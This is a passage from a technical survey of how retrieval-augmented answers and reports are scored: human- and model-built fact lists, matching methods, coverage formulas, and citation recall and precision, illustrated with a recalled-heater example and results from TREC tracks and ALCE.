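
The limit of 30 keeps the list short while the model reads, but it could also cause omissions. Once the list is full, the model can add a new fact only by dropping or merging another. A dropped fact can return only if a later passage repeats it. If only one notice mentions the faulty thermostat, the model has one chance to add it to the heater list, but it can add the recall from any of the news stories. The labelling prompt contains the query and the units but no passages, so the model labels units as vital based on its general idea of a good answer.

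The table compares the model's lists with the human lists for the same topics. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Topics | List | Average units | Share vital | Vital units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Written by assessors | 13.7 | 59% | 8.1 |
| 20 | Made by the model | 18.7 | 70% | 13.1 |
| 36 | Edited by assessors | 14.1 | 61% | 8.6 |
| 36 | Made by the model | 18.2 | 66% | 12.0 |

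Assessors marked about eight facts as essential to an answer, while the model marked 12 or 13. The model seems to have treated the limit on list length as a target, since its lists averaged nearly 20 units although the prompt allowed shorter ones.

The main advantage of a handwritten list is that a person decides what matters before seeing any model's suggestions, so the model that wrote the answers has no part in setting the standard. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz compares having one LLM judge another to a fifth-grader grading their own essays. If the model that makes a list misses the same point as the model under test, the list cannot reveal the omission, which is also true of lists built from model summaries.

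Editing takes less than half as much work and still has a person check every unit. Pradeep and colleagues say the hour that assessors spent on each topic suggests they were not simply approving the drafts. The cuts are stronger evidence, since the drafts had 30 units and the edited lists averaged 14. However, deleting a bad unit is easier than noticing a missing one. An editor who reads a fluent list of 30 facts about the heater may not ask whether the thermostat should be there too. Dietz similarly objects that people who see a machine's proposal first tend to adopt it, especially under time pressure. Pradeep and colleagues themselves suggest that the drafts may have anchored the editors, because scores from the fully automatic method agreed better with scores from edited lists than with scores from handwritten ones.

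A model's list takes little effort to produce, so every topic can have one. A system's performance varies so much from topic to topic that 301 imperfect lists may rank systems better than 20 good ones. But an unchecked list is much less reliable for finding what a particular answer lacks.

### Later attempts to combine people and models

The 2025 RAG track replaced the single model with several. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 Thinking 32B and GPT-OSS 120B each proposed units independently. GPT-4.1 then merged the four lists and removed duplicates. If one model misses a fact, another may include it, although the merged list still depends on GPT-4.1. For some topics, assessors then edited the merged list by rewording units, splitting complex ones and changing labels.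 Assessors no longer wrote any lists from scratch.

The requests also changed, from short search queries to "narratives" of several sentences. One covers the societal impact of sports, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, as well as equipment, training and mindset. Two GPT-4.1 models divided each narrative into at most ten subtopics, and people reviewed the result. The model or an assessor then assigned every unit to a subtopic, creating a new one for units that did not fit. With subtopics, an evaluator can see, for example, that an answer has six facts about athletes' pay and none about equipment, which a flat list of 20 units would not show.

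Models had also written the narratives from clusters of related search queries, so no real person had made the sports request. The assessors could only judge which facts someone asking such a question would probably want.

Dietz instead proposes that a person decide what matters and a model help with the wording. The expert reads anonymized answers from several systems in random order, highlights useful passages and writes short notes. In one example, the expert highlights a passage about Mexico's avocado industry and notes a rise in crime due to the fruit's popularity. A model then turns the note into a question in a standard form, which the expert can edit. The tool also shows which answers the new unit would match, so the expert can reword the unit if it is too narrow or too general.

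The expert sorts the units into "must have", "should have" and "avoid". The "avoid" category is for wrong or unwanted content, which on a heater list might include the claim that owners can repair the thermostat themselves. This claim would not affect an ordinary coverage score, although it could do more harm than many omissions.

Dietz describes a prototype and does not test whether it produces better lists. The expert also starts from the systems' answers, as the TREC assessors did in 2003. This avoids anchoring the expert to a proposed list, but a fact that every system missed still has to come from the expert's knowledge.

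### Starting from what the reader wants to know

An evaluator can also start with the questions a reader needs answered and then look for the answers in the documents. In two TREC tracks on report writing, the assessors who wrote the report requests did this.

In the NeuCLIR track, each request had a background and a problem statement. In one, a Hollywood reporter writing about *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* wanted to know when each was the highest-grossing film and what had been done to bring people back to the cinema. The assessor wrote a sample report by hand and used it to decide which questions a good report would have to answer. After the systems had submitted their reports, assessors revised the questions so that each asked for one thing and could be answered with a phrase, and labelled them vital or okay. They then went through every relevant document and every document cited in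 any report, adding answers and linking each one to its sources, so the list was not limited to what the sample report covered.

The lists averaged about 14 questions. Because the questions came from the request, some had no answer in the documents. On average, this was true of 3.5 questions per request in Persian (a quarter of the list), 2.6 in Chinese and 0.9 in Russian. A report that can cite only Persian news cannot answer those questions, so an evaluator has to decide whether to count them. If they count, even the best possible report will score well below 1, but if they are left out, the score will not show that some of the reader's questions are still unanswered.

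RAGTIME, which replaced NeuCLIR in 2025, put more weight on who was requesting the report. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes requests for reports based on Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian news. In one, an archaeologist leading an expedition to South America asks about theories of how and why the Incas built Machu Picchu. A tourist could send the same problem statement with a different background and need a different report. Eleven of the track's 50 problem statements appeared with two backgrounds.

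The assessors made each list in two phases. In the first, they read the pooled documents, which included the top three from each search run and up to three cited for each sentence of each report. The first time they saw a useful fact, they marked it and wrote it down in English. In the second phase, they considered the requester's background and chose the broad questions that a good report should answer. They then selected the facts that addressed those questions and rewrote them as specific questions with answers. Because all the facts were now in English, one person could decide what belonged in the report without knowing four languages.

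The track also had a dry run, in which the assessors stopped after the first phase and an LLM turned the marked passages into questions. Those lists averaged 146.1 questions per request, compared with 16.0 for the assessors' lists in the main evaluation. The difference mostly shows how much useful information remains when nobody selects from it. It is not a reliable comparison of people and models, because the requests were different and the dry run had no selection phase.

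Reports in the dry run could have at most 2,000 characters. A list of 146 questions leaves about 14 characters for each answer, while a list of 16 leaves 125, enough for a sentence. No system could have scored well on the longer lists, so a low score would not have shown that a report left out anything it should have included. How long a list should be therefore depends on the length of the text. RAGTIME also used its assessors' questions to score reports of up to 10,000 characters, from which a reader could reasonably expect more.

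For 2026, the organizers planned a new task in which systems propose a fixed number of questions that a report should answer. Assessors would match the proposals to their own questions, and a system's score would depend on how many of the assessors' questions its proposals covered. This would directly test whether a model can identify what a requester needs, which current evaluations test only through the finished report.

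### Lists from a single source

Pooling is unnecessary when one document already contains the answer. For *FreshStack*, Thakur, Lin and colleagues (2025) took questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and kept only those with an answer marked as accepted. They then had GPT-4o break each question and its answer into essential facts. The resulting 672 questions cover five programming topics and average 3.0 to 3.5 facts each, depending on the topic. A machine learning expert checked the facts for one topic and found that they captured the crucial information.

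The accepted answer is a kind of model answer, though it wasn't written for an evaluation. A programmer wrote it to solve one person's problem, so its facts were probably useful. But it may leave out a second solution that would have worked just as well, and a response scored against a list made from it would get no credit for including that solution.

Thakur and colleagues also checked the units against technical documents from public software projects, using GPT-4o to judge which of the retrieved documents supported each unit. They first dropped questions with no relevant document, then removed every question with at least one unsupported unit, about a third of the questions on average. This ensures that a system can find every fact on the remaining lists, but it also makes the collection easier than real life, where the documentation often covers only part of a problem.

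Other methods extract units from one retrieved passage at a time. *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (2025) gives a model a question and a passage that may be useful, and asks for complete statements of about 10 to 20 words. Each statement needs a clear subject, verb and object, and a time or place where necessary, and should avoid pronouns. "It was recalled in May" would be useless on a list because nobody could tell what "it" was. The prompt also specifies that a statement should help answer the question, and that being prominent in the passage is not enough.

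A model given only one passage can judge whether a fact is relevant to the question, but not whether it is more important than facts in other passages or whether another passage contradicts it. A fact that appears in ten passages will also produce ten similar units. This extraction step is simpler than AutoNuggetizer's running list, but it leaves more work for the merging and selection steps.

### How finely to divide the facts

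Lists differ widely in length even when the texts they are meant to score are similar. The handwritten, edited and machine-made lists of the 2024 RAG track averaged between 14 and 19 units, partly because the track's rules capped most of them at 20. *NuggetIndex* (2026) uses the RAVine collection, also based on web passages, which has 3,182 units for 84 queries, or about 38 per query, half of them vital. A coverage of 0.5 means about seven facts on a handwritten RAG track list and 19 on an average RAVine list, so scores from different collections are not comparable.

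How an assessor divides the facts in a list determines how much each subject counts. One query in the 2024 RAG track was about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. The edited list had a vital unit for selling slaves to European traders, and three okay units for selling war captives, criminals and debtors. Of these four, a sample answer contained only the vital unit. If all four counted equally, the answer would get a quarter of the credit for this subject, but if only vital units counted, it would get full credit. The okay label can therefore keep a subject from counting too much when an assessor divides it more finely than the rest.

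Duplicates also give a subject extra weight. Lin and Demner-Fushman reproduce a list for AARP, an American organization for older people, on which "Receives millions for product endorsements" and "Receives millions from product endorsements" are separate units. Model-written lists have the same problem. AutoNuggetizer's prompt forbids redundancy, but one of its lists for the slave trade query had two vital units that are hard to tell apart: that the rulers' involvement was crucial for the trade, and that their cooperation enabled it on a large scale. Whether these are the same fact is a matter of judgment, since a historian might want to distinguish "crucial" from "enabled".

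*DoGMaTiQ* (2026) makes merging a separate step. It has models write many questions with answers, then groups the questions that paraphrase each other. A model selects the question from each group that best represents what the requester wants to know. The program deletes empty answers such as "none" or "unknown", a model checks the rest, and questions left without an answer are deleted. A model then decides whether a text must give all the answers to a question or just one. For "In which years did shops sell the heater?", a useful reply needs 2022, 2023 and 2024. For "What is one way to get a refund?", any correct method is enough. RAGTIME's assessors did not make this distinction, and any one answer earned full credit.

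Removing duplicates will not shorten a list enough if it contains 146 different questions. In *Too Many Questions*, Dietz, Farzi and colleagues (2026) aim for a short list by selecting units according to how well they separate good systems from each other. They take pairs of passages where an automatic judge prefers one, and turn the differences into units, such as a detail that only the preferred passage contains.

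Keeping only the facts that separate systems is a sensible way to choose units for a ranking, but it can remove the facts that matter most to a reader. If every heater summary mentions the recall, the recall doesn't separate any two systems and is dropped from the list. The instruction to stop using the heater is also dropped if every summary leaves it out. A list meant to reveal omissions has to include that instruction, even though it currently gives every system the same score.

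## Matching a text to the list and computing the score

Once a fact list exists, an evaluator matches the text to it and computes a score from the matches. A single matching decision can have a large effect, as in the heater example, where rejecting "several fires" as a match for C can halve the summary's score.

### Counting shared words

The classic automatic method never makes a decision about any particular fact. Chin-Yew Lin's *ROUGE* (2004), short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, introduced measures that count the words and word sequences a summary shares with human summaries. For single words, the recall version is:

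ROUGE-1 recall = reference words that also occur in the summary / all reference words

ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appear in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

Evaluators normally compare whole summaries, but single sentences can show the problem. Fact D is "Owners should stop using the heater". The sentence "Unplug it and leave it off for good" gives the same advice but shares none of D's six words, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 0. "Owners should keep using the heater" gives the opposite advice but scores 0.83 because it shares five of those words. "Owners reported two fires" scores 0.75 against fact C, although the number is wrong.

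The same thing happens with full answers. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark for cited answers. One part, ELI5, consists of how, why and what questions from a Reddit forum. On these questions, the top search result, returned unedited as the answer, scored 19.1 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, close to the 20.6 for ChatGPT's answers. On a measure of whether answers included specific claims, the search result scored 3.0 and ChatGPT 12.0. Giving ChatGPT better passages raised its claim score to 21.3 but its ROUGE-L score only to 21.2.

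### Questions and entailment

An evaluator can instead rewrite each unit as a question with an answer. C becomes "How many fires did owners report?", with the answer "twelve". A summary that mentions "a dozen fires" gets credit, and one that mentions "several fires" does not. The question shows which detail a summary must include, but someone has to choose that detail. If the question were "Did owners report any fires?", both summaries would get credit.

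The simplest method checks whether the answer appears word for word in the text. ALCE does this for ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each have several short answers, and also accepts listed alternative names. This works for names and dates but not for advice like D, which a writer can phrase in many ways. Gao and colleagues also tried having a model answer the questions from the text, but found the results less stable and left them out.

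LLMs have made the approach more practical. In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) scored the same reports with two evaluators, Auto-ARGUE and MiRAGE. Auto-ARGUE uses an LLM to check which questions a report answers correctly, and gives credit only if the report also cites a document that contains the answer. MiRAGE splits each unit into smaller claims and doesn't require a citation for its coverage score. For one system's reports on the 2024 NeuCLIR requests, average coverage was about 0.56 with Auto-ARGUE and 0.73 with MiRAGE. The citation rule probably explains part of the gap, though the evaluators differ in other ways. A coverage score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether uncited facts count.

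An entailment model can check whether a text implies each claim on the list, without using questions. For ELI5, Gao and colleagues had an early GPT model break each human answer into three claims, which averaged 14 words each. TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, then checked whether the system's answer implied each claim. The researchers inspected 120 claims and found 112 relevant to the question and faithful to the human answer. They also labelled 120 pairs of answers and claims by hand, and TRUE's results matched 80% of their labels.

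That figure is weaker evidence of good matching than it seems. According to TRUE, ChatGPT's answers contained only 12% of the claims. If claims were about as rare in the hand-labelled sample, a model that always answered "no" would have been right 88% of the time. Judging a matcher requires knowing what share of the expressed facts it found and what share of its matches were correct.

### Full, partial or no match

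A yes-or-no test works badly when a text expresses only part of a unit. Suppose the heater list combined A and B into "The maker has recalled the model because of a faulty thermostat". A summary that reports the recall but not its cause does not imply this unit, so an entailment test gives it no credit. The table shows how each method would treat three difficult cases if it worked as intended.

| Unit | Text | Shared words | Question and answer | Entailment | LLM judge |
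|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners should stop using the heater | Unplug it and leave it off for good | 0 | match | match | full |
| Owners reported twelve fires | Owners reported two fires | 0.75 | no match | no match | partial or none |
| The maker has recalled the model because of a faulty thermostat | The maker has recalled the model | 0.55 | depends on the question | no match | partial |

An LLM judge can label a unit as partially supported, as well as supported or not supported. In the 2024 RAG track, Pradeep and colleagues gave GPT-4o the query, a system's answer and up to ten units at a time, and asked it to assign one of these three labels to each unit. In the prompt, they defined a partial match only as a unit that is "partially captured", gave no examples and told the model not to explain its labels.

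In the slave trade example, one vital unit was that African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms. The sample answer mentioned "economic benefits" the rulers received in exchange, and GPT-4o labelled the unit "partially supported". That seems reasonable, but a stricter judge could just as well have chosen "not supported", because the answer never mentions weapons.

More detailed instructions leave less room for such differences. In the prompt from *MemGuard* (2026), which checks whether an AI system has retrieved the right memories, a paraphrase or anything that logically implies the whole unit counts as covering it. The unit is partially covered if related information appears but a value, name, date or relationship is missing or imprecise, and not covered if the information is absent or entirely wrong. Under these rules "several fires" is clearly partial, but "two fires" is still borderline,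 since one could call it imprecise or wrong.

Dietz also has the judge record the evidence for each label. If the judge quotes "several fires" as its reason for a partial match, a person can check the decision without rereading the whole report. *LongRecall* (2025) takes a similar approach. It criticizes both shallow word matching and opaque overall judgements, and breaks the assessment into smaller steps. On several question-answering benchmarks, this produced fewer false and missed matches than the comparison methods.

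Partial labels often point to a fault in the list, such as a unit that combines several claims. For the sports request in the 2025 RAG track, one vital unit given by Upadhyay and colleagues was that business interests shape athlete pay, media rights and management structures. An answer could discuss two of these at length and still get only a partial match. Assessors can split such units when they edit a list, but an evaluator can also avoid creating them. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) merges key points with a prompt that requires one idea per item and keeps two points separate if their focus differs even slightly.

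However, splitting units changes the score. With A and B combined, the heater list has seven units and the summary fully expresses two, for a coverage of 0.29. With A and B separate, the summary fully expresses three of eight, or 0.375.

### The formulas

Coverage scores differ in which units they count and in what they accept as a match.

| Score | Formula for one text |
|---|---|
| All-unit recall | fully matched units / all units |
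| Strict vital recall | fully matched vital units / all vital units |
| Claim recall (ALCE) | claims the answer implies / 3 |
| Key point recall | key points the answer expresses / all key points |
| Sub-narrative coverage | subtopics with at least one fully matched unit / all subtopics |

Pradeep and colleagues used strict vital recall as their main measure. Claim recall is coarse, because an answer checked against three claims can score only 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Key point recall checks whether the answer expresses each fact that a model has extracted from retrieved documents.

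The heater summary expresses A, C and G, so its all-unit recall is 3/8, or 0.375. If A to D are vital, its strict vital recall is 2/4, or 0.50. If the summary instead mentioned "several fires" and the judge labeled C a partial match, a strict rule would give C no credit, while a more lenient rule might give it half credit.

| Score | "Twelve fires" | "Several fires" |
|---|---|---|
| All units, strict | 3/8 = 0.375 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
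| All units, half credit | 3/8 = 0.375 | 2.5/8 = 0.31 |
| Vital units, strict | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Vital units, half credit | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1.5/4 = 0.375 |

One vague word halves the strict vital score, mainly because there are only four vital units. Giving partial matches half credit softens the effect, but a summary that alludes vaguely to all eight facts then gets 0.50, the same as one that states four precisely and omits the rest. Under strict scoring, the first gets 0 and the second 0.50. Publishing the number of full and partial matches would let readers see the difference.

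Sub-narrative coverage comes from the 2025 RAG track, where every unit belongs to a subtopic of the request. A subtopic counts as covered if the answer fully expresses at least one of its units. Suppose the heater list has four subtopics: the danger (A, B and C), advice for owners (D and E), which heaters are affected (F and G) and the effect on the company (H). The summary covers the first and third, so it scores 2/4. This makes it clear that the summary has no advice. But a summary that mentioned refunds would get full credit for advice even if it didn't tell owners to stop using the heater.

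Sub-narrative coverage is usually much higher than strict vital recall because one unit is enough to count a subtopic as covered. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, the best run in the human-labelled evaluation covered 70% of the subtopics requesters had asked about but fully expressed only 39% of the vital units, which are the essential facts.

Complete coverage is the wrong goal for some requests. ALCE includes questions that ask for a list, such as the films an actress has appeared in. These questions have 13 correct answers on average. Gao and colleagues assume that many people want only a few examples, so they give full marks for any five correct answers.

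To score a whole system, evaluators usually calculate coverage for each request and then average the results. Pooling all the units instead gives requests with long lists more influence. If a system covers all 3 units for one request and 3 of 30 for another, the average is 0.55 and the pooled score is 0.18.

### Human and machine labels on the same lists

In the 2024 RAG track, NIST assessors and GPT-4o labelled the same answers from 45 runs using the same lists, which allows a direct comparison of human and machine matching. The assessors did not see any model's labels. The table, from Pradeep and colleagues, shows the share of units with each label.

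| List | Labelled by | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by assessors (36 topics) | Assessors | 35.6% | 6.6% | 57.9% |
| | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 18.7% | 54.1% |
| Written by assessors (20 topics) | Assessors | 33.6% | 3.5% | 62.9% |
| | GPT-4o | 24.6% | 17.6% | 57.8% |

Pradeep and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was somewhat stricter than the assessors. It gave fewer full matches, but it also labelled fewer units as absent. The main difference is that it used the partial label three to five times as often. If partial matches earned half credit, the average score on the edited lists would be 38.9% with the assessors' labels and 36.6% with GPT-4o's, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. Under strict scoring, the gap is 8.4 points.

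Two sets of labels can have similar averages but disagree about many particular facts. On the edited lists, the assessors and GPT-4o both chose "full" for 23.8% of the units. The assessors agreed with about seven in eight of GPT-4o's full matches, but GPT-4o agreed with only two thirds of theirs. The assessors chose "full" for about one in six of the units that GPT-4o did not, so someone using strict machine labels to look for omissions would get many false alarms. They should at least check the partial matches by hand.

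The assessors' labels are also an imperfect standard. For each topic, the same assessor worked on the list and labelled the answers. This keeps the interpretation of each unit consistent, but nobody measured how often a second assessor would have disagreed. Pradeep and colleagues also warn that another model or prompt might behave differently.

The 2025 results support this. Upadhyay and colleagues give strict vital scores for 20 runs with labels from both NIST assessors and GPT-4.1, again on the same edited lists. All 20 runs scored higher with GPT-4.1's labels, and the average rose from about 0.25 to 0.34. In 2024, GPT-4o had given fewer full matches than people, whereas GPT-4.1 apparently gave more. The requests and lists had changed as well as the model, so it is unclear what caused the reversal. Adjusting the 2025 GPT-4.1 scores upward to correct for the strictness seen in 2024 would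 have moved them further from the scores based on human labels. Scores based on human and machine labels should not appear in the same comparison unless someone has labelled a sample both ways.

### The effect of length

Longer texts have more room for facts, and coverage scores do not penalize the extra words, so a system could raise its coverage by copying out everything it found. Gao and colleagues showed the effect of length by using the top search result as the answer to each ASQA question. The whole passage, about 100 words long, contained 35.1% of the correct short answers, while its first two sentences contained 18.9%. Both versions quoted their source exactly and had nearly perfect citation scores, so only the coverage score reflected how much the shorter one left out.

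The usual remedy is a length limit, such as the 400 words allowed in the RAG track. The limit has to suit the list. The edited 2024 lists had about 14 units of seven tokens each, so an answer could have stated every unit in roughly 100 words. The limit therefore does not explain why the assessors found only about a third of the units fully expressed.

Without a limit, evaluators can report matched units per sentence alongside coverage. The heater summary has three matched units in four sentences, or 0.75 per sentence. A ten-sentence summary with six matched units has twice the coverage but only 0.6 units per sentence. This figure can't replace coverage, because the single sentence "The maker has recalled the model" would score 1.0. A writer can also raise it by joining short sentences, so units per 100 words would be a safer measure.

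Asking for a longer answer doesn't always produce more facts. In *Decompose, Estimate, Select*, Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel (2026) asked a small model for answers of about eighteen sentences instead of twelve, using the same documents. Its coverage of the 2024 RAG track's units was 0.003 lower. Evaluators should therefore measure the actual length of answers rather than assume that systems use all the space they have.

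### Facts lost in search and facts lost in writing

A coverage score does not show why a fact is missing, but an evaluator can find out by matching the same list to the documents that the system retrieved. Suppose the heater system found documents with A, C, D, E, G and H, but its summary has only A, C and G. The summary lacks five facts. The search did not find the thermostat (B) or the sales dates (F). It did find the instruction to stop using the heater (D), the refunds (E) and the share price (H), but the system left them out when it wrote the summary.

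Tu and colleagues call the share of available units that reach the text the transfer rate. If a text takes all its facts from the retrieved documents, then:

coverage = retrieval coverage × transfer rate

For the heater, retrieval coverage is 6/8 and the transfer rate is 3/6, which gives 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375. The two factors need different fixes. Better search could add B and F, but it would not help with D.

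This analysis requires a record of which documents contain which units. CoverageBench provides one for seven collections with 334 topics in total. It measures retrieval coverage by subtopic recall, the share of units that appear in at least one of the top documents. For the 2024 RAG track, the best of six search set-ups had a subtopic recall of 0.94 with 20 documents. The track's answers fully expressed only about a third of the units, which suggests that most of the loss occurred in writing. But this comparison is rough because the answers came from other systems, many with their own search methods.

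A model made some of these links between units and documents. For RAGTIME, Samuel and colleagues asked a Llama model, for each pair, whether the document contained the specified answer. It found 72% of the links that could be inferred from the assessors' work. When the researchers examined 60 of the links it had missed, only 17 were real. If that sample is typical, the model found about 90% of the real links. Errors in these links can distort the diagnosis. If the model wrongly marks a document as mentioning the thermostat, the evaluator will blame the writing for a failure of search.

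Document length also matters, because a longer document is likely to contain more units. RAGTIME documents average 404 words, while the passages in CAsT, another CoverageBench collection, average 60. The top 20 results therefore total about 8,000 words in RAGTIME and 1,200 in CAsT.

ALCE gives an early example of both kinds of loss. On ASQA, the top five passages contained 56.8% of the correct short answers, and GPT-4's answers based on them contained 41.3%. With 20 passages, the passages contained 70.3%, but GPT-4's answers contained only 44.4%. On ELI5, Gao and colleagues selected the five passages that together contained the most claims. These passages contained 31.8% of the claims and ChatGPT's answers contained 21.3%, so at least 33% of the available claims were lost in writing. With ordinary search, the top five passages contained only 9.6% of the claims, but the answers contained 12.0%.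 ChatGPT probably supplied some claims from memory, so the formula above does not always hold.

Tu and colleagues tested the effect of better retrieval more directly. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer the 2024 RAG track's queries from ten documents, and changed only how they chose the documents. One method used an ordinary ranking, and another tried to cover as many subquestions as possible. The third used the record of which documents contained which units, information no real system would have.

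| Choice of documents | Retrieval coverage | Transfer rate | Answer coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 0.791 | 0.294 | 0.239 |
| Chosen to cover subquestions | 0.799 | 0.326 | 0.266 |
| Chosen using the record | 0.888 | 0.275 | 0.247 |

The third method found clearly more of the units, but its answers did not contain significantly more. In every case, about two thirds of the available units were missing from the answer. Tu and colleagues then had the model criticize its answer, name which of the ten documents it had underused and write a new answer from the same documents. After two rounds, answer coverage rose from 0.266 to 0.308 and strict vital recall from 0.338 to 0.424, so the model could have used more of its documents the first time. This was a small model from 2024, and a stronger one would probably leave fewer facts out of its answer.

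*Beyond Relevance* reaches a more favourable conclusion about retrieval. The study combined 15 search set-ups with several report-writing systems and calculated the Pearson correlation between retrieval coverage and report coverage. The table shows the results for the 19 NeuCLIR requests. The first two columns of figures treat each combination of a request and a search set-up as a separate case. The last column compares the set-ups' averages over all requests.

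| Report-writing system | Subtopic recall, single requests | Document relevance (nDCG), single requests | Subtopic recall, averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher, one query | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-Researcher, three queries | 0.29 | -0.01 | 0.59 |
| Bullet List, ten queries | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| LangGraph, repeated searches | 0.22 | -0.02 | 0.16 |

For single requests, the share of units in the documents predicted report coverage better than the documents' relevance did. The relationship was strongest for the system that searched only once, because the researchers measured retrieval coverage on the results for the original request, while the other systems wrote further queries and received different documents. LangGraph's low correlations therefore do not show that its documents were unimportant. To diagnose such a system, an evaluator has to save the documents it used and match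 the list to those.

The correlations for single requests may also overstate the effect of search, because they mix easy and hard requests. If little has been written about a subject, both the documents and the report will score poorly whichever search method the system uses. The averages avoid this problem but rest on only 15 set-ups.

The two studies are compatible. *Beyond Relevance* tested search set-ups that ranged from poor to good, with subtopic recall on NeuCLIR from 0.55 to 0.87, whereas Tu and colleagues started at 0.79. Better search probably helps most when the retrieved documents lack many of the facts. When the documents already contain most of the facts, as in the 2024 RAG track, it matters more which ones the writing model includes.

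## Measuring citation recall in cited reports

Systems that search before they write usually cite documents so that readers can check the facts in their reports. Researchers use citation recall to measure how well these systems cite, but they use that name or similar ones for three different quantities.

Suppose the heater summary now has citations. The sentences about the recall (A) and the ignored complaint (X) each cite a document that fully supports the sentence. The sentence about twelve fires (C) cites a news story that mentions fires but gives no number. The sentence about the two factories (G) has no citation. All four sentences are still true, and other documents in the file support C and G.

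| Quantity | Share measured | Heater summary |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | Sentences in the text that their citations fully support | 2/4 |
| Cited coverage | Required facts that correct citations back up | 1/8 |
| Source recall | Sources in an expert's report that the text also cites | 2/6 |

The last figure assumes that an expert's report on the heater cites six documents, and that the summary cites two of them.

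Most benchmarks use the table's definition of "citation recall". This metric detects missing citations but not missing content because its denominator, like that of faithfulness, comes from what the system wrote. A system can therefore raise its score by writing less. A report containing only the sentence "The maker has recalled the model" would have a citation recall of 1.0 if it cited the recall notice. Adding "Owners should stop using the heater" without a citation would cut the score to 0.5, although owners need that sentence more than any other.

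### How ALCE scores citations

ALCE, Gao and colleagues' benchmark for answers with citations, splits an answer into sentences, each of which can cite up to three passages of about 100 words. It joins the passages each sentence cites into one text and uses the entailment model TRUE to check whether that text implies the sentence. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and passes the check, and 0 otherwise. Citation recall is the average score over all sentences.

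Because ALCE joins the cited passages, several can support a sentence together. Suppose a sentence states that the maker has recalled the model and is offering refunds, and it cites one passage that announces the recall and another that explains the refunds. Neither passage implies the whole sentence, but together they do, so the sentence scores 1.

Citation precision is an average over citations. A citation c for a sentence s is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

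- c alone does not imply s.
- The other citations for s, without c, do imply s.

A citation scores 1 if its sentence passed the recall test and the citation is not irrelevant. In the heater summary, the citations for A and X score 1. The citation for C scores 0 because its sentence failed the recall test. Precision is therefore 2/3, compared with a recall of 2/4.

The precision rule can reject useful citations. Suppose the sentence about the recall and the refunds cites two news stories about the recall as well as the refund page. If either story were removed, the other citations would still support the sentence, so ALCE counts both stories as irrelevant and precision is 1/3. But removing both would leave the claim about the recall unsupported. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) avoid this problem in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They accept a citation that supports part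 of a sentence if the citations together support all of it and no single citation does. All three citations would pass under this rule. Gao and colleagues did not adopt it because they had no model that could reliably recognize partial support.

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, proposed an automatic alternative that accepts a citation if adding it to some of the others completes the support for the statement. This raised GPT-3.5's precision on ALCE's ELI5 questions from 24.9 to 47.2 out of 100 for the same answers. Precision scores are therefore comparable only if they are calculated with the same rule.

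Gao and colleagues compared TRUE's judgments with human judgments on a sample of answers. The two matched for 85% of sentences (kappa 0.70) and 78% of citations (kappa 0.53). TRUE detected 82% of the sentences with insufficient citations, and 84% of the sentences it flagged were flagged correctly. It was less reliable at detecting irrelevant citations, since about a third of those it flagged were relevant.

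The average citation recall scores from people and TRUE were also close, at 74.7 and 75.3 for ChatGPT's ordinary answers to the ASQA questions. When ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and a program kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points but the human score rose by only 4.6. Choosing answers by their automatic score also favors answers that the scorer has overrated, so developers who use automatic citation recall to improve a system should have people check the result.

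ALCE's results also show that citation recall reveals little about content. The table gives scores out of 100 for ChatGPT's answers to the ELI5 questions.

| How ChatGPT answered | Expected claims covered | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| From five retrieved passages | 12.0 | 51.1 |
| Same, keeping the best-cited of four answers | 11.4 | 69.3 |
| From memory, with citations added by a program | 18.6 | 15.5 |

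The answers from memory covered the most claims but had by far the worst citations. Gao and colleagues found that these answers were often correct but did not resemble any retrieved passage, so it was hard to find citations for them afterwards. Copying has the opposite effect. The unedited search results on ASQA had nearly perfect citations but left out most of the expected answers.

### Search engines in 2023

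Liu, Zhang and Liang had people judge the citations of commercial search engines that write answers. Bing Chat had a citation recall of 58.7%, against 67.6% for NeevaAI, so it left more of its text without full support. Its citations were more accurate, though, with a precision of 89.5% against NeevaAI's 72.0%.

The gap between the two engines also depended on the questions. On essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam, they had almost the same recall (55.6% and 55.3%). On queries from the how-to site WikiHow, NeevaAI led 72.5% to 50.7%. These products have since changed or disappeared, but the audit remains influential because TREC modelled its support scores on it.

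### Sentences that need no citation

ALCE counts a sentence without a citation as a failure, even if it needs no source, like "There are several things to consider." Gao and colleagues accept this because they found that almost all sentences in model-written answers contain information worth citing.

Qian and colleagues try to exempt the rest automatically by ignoring any uncited sentence that the retrieved passages, taken together, do not imply. This removes empty phrases but also made-up claims. If the heater summary stated without a citation that three people had died, and no document mentioned any deaths, the false sentence would not count. A system could then raise its score by leaving citations off the claims it made up. In Qian and colleagues' tests on ASQA and ELI5, the exemption changed recall by about three points at most, a small benefit given this loophole.

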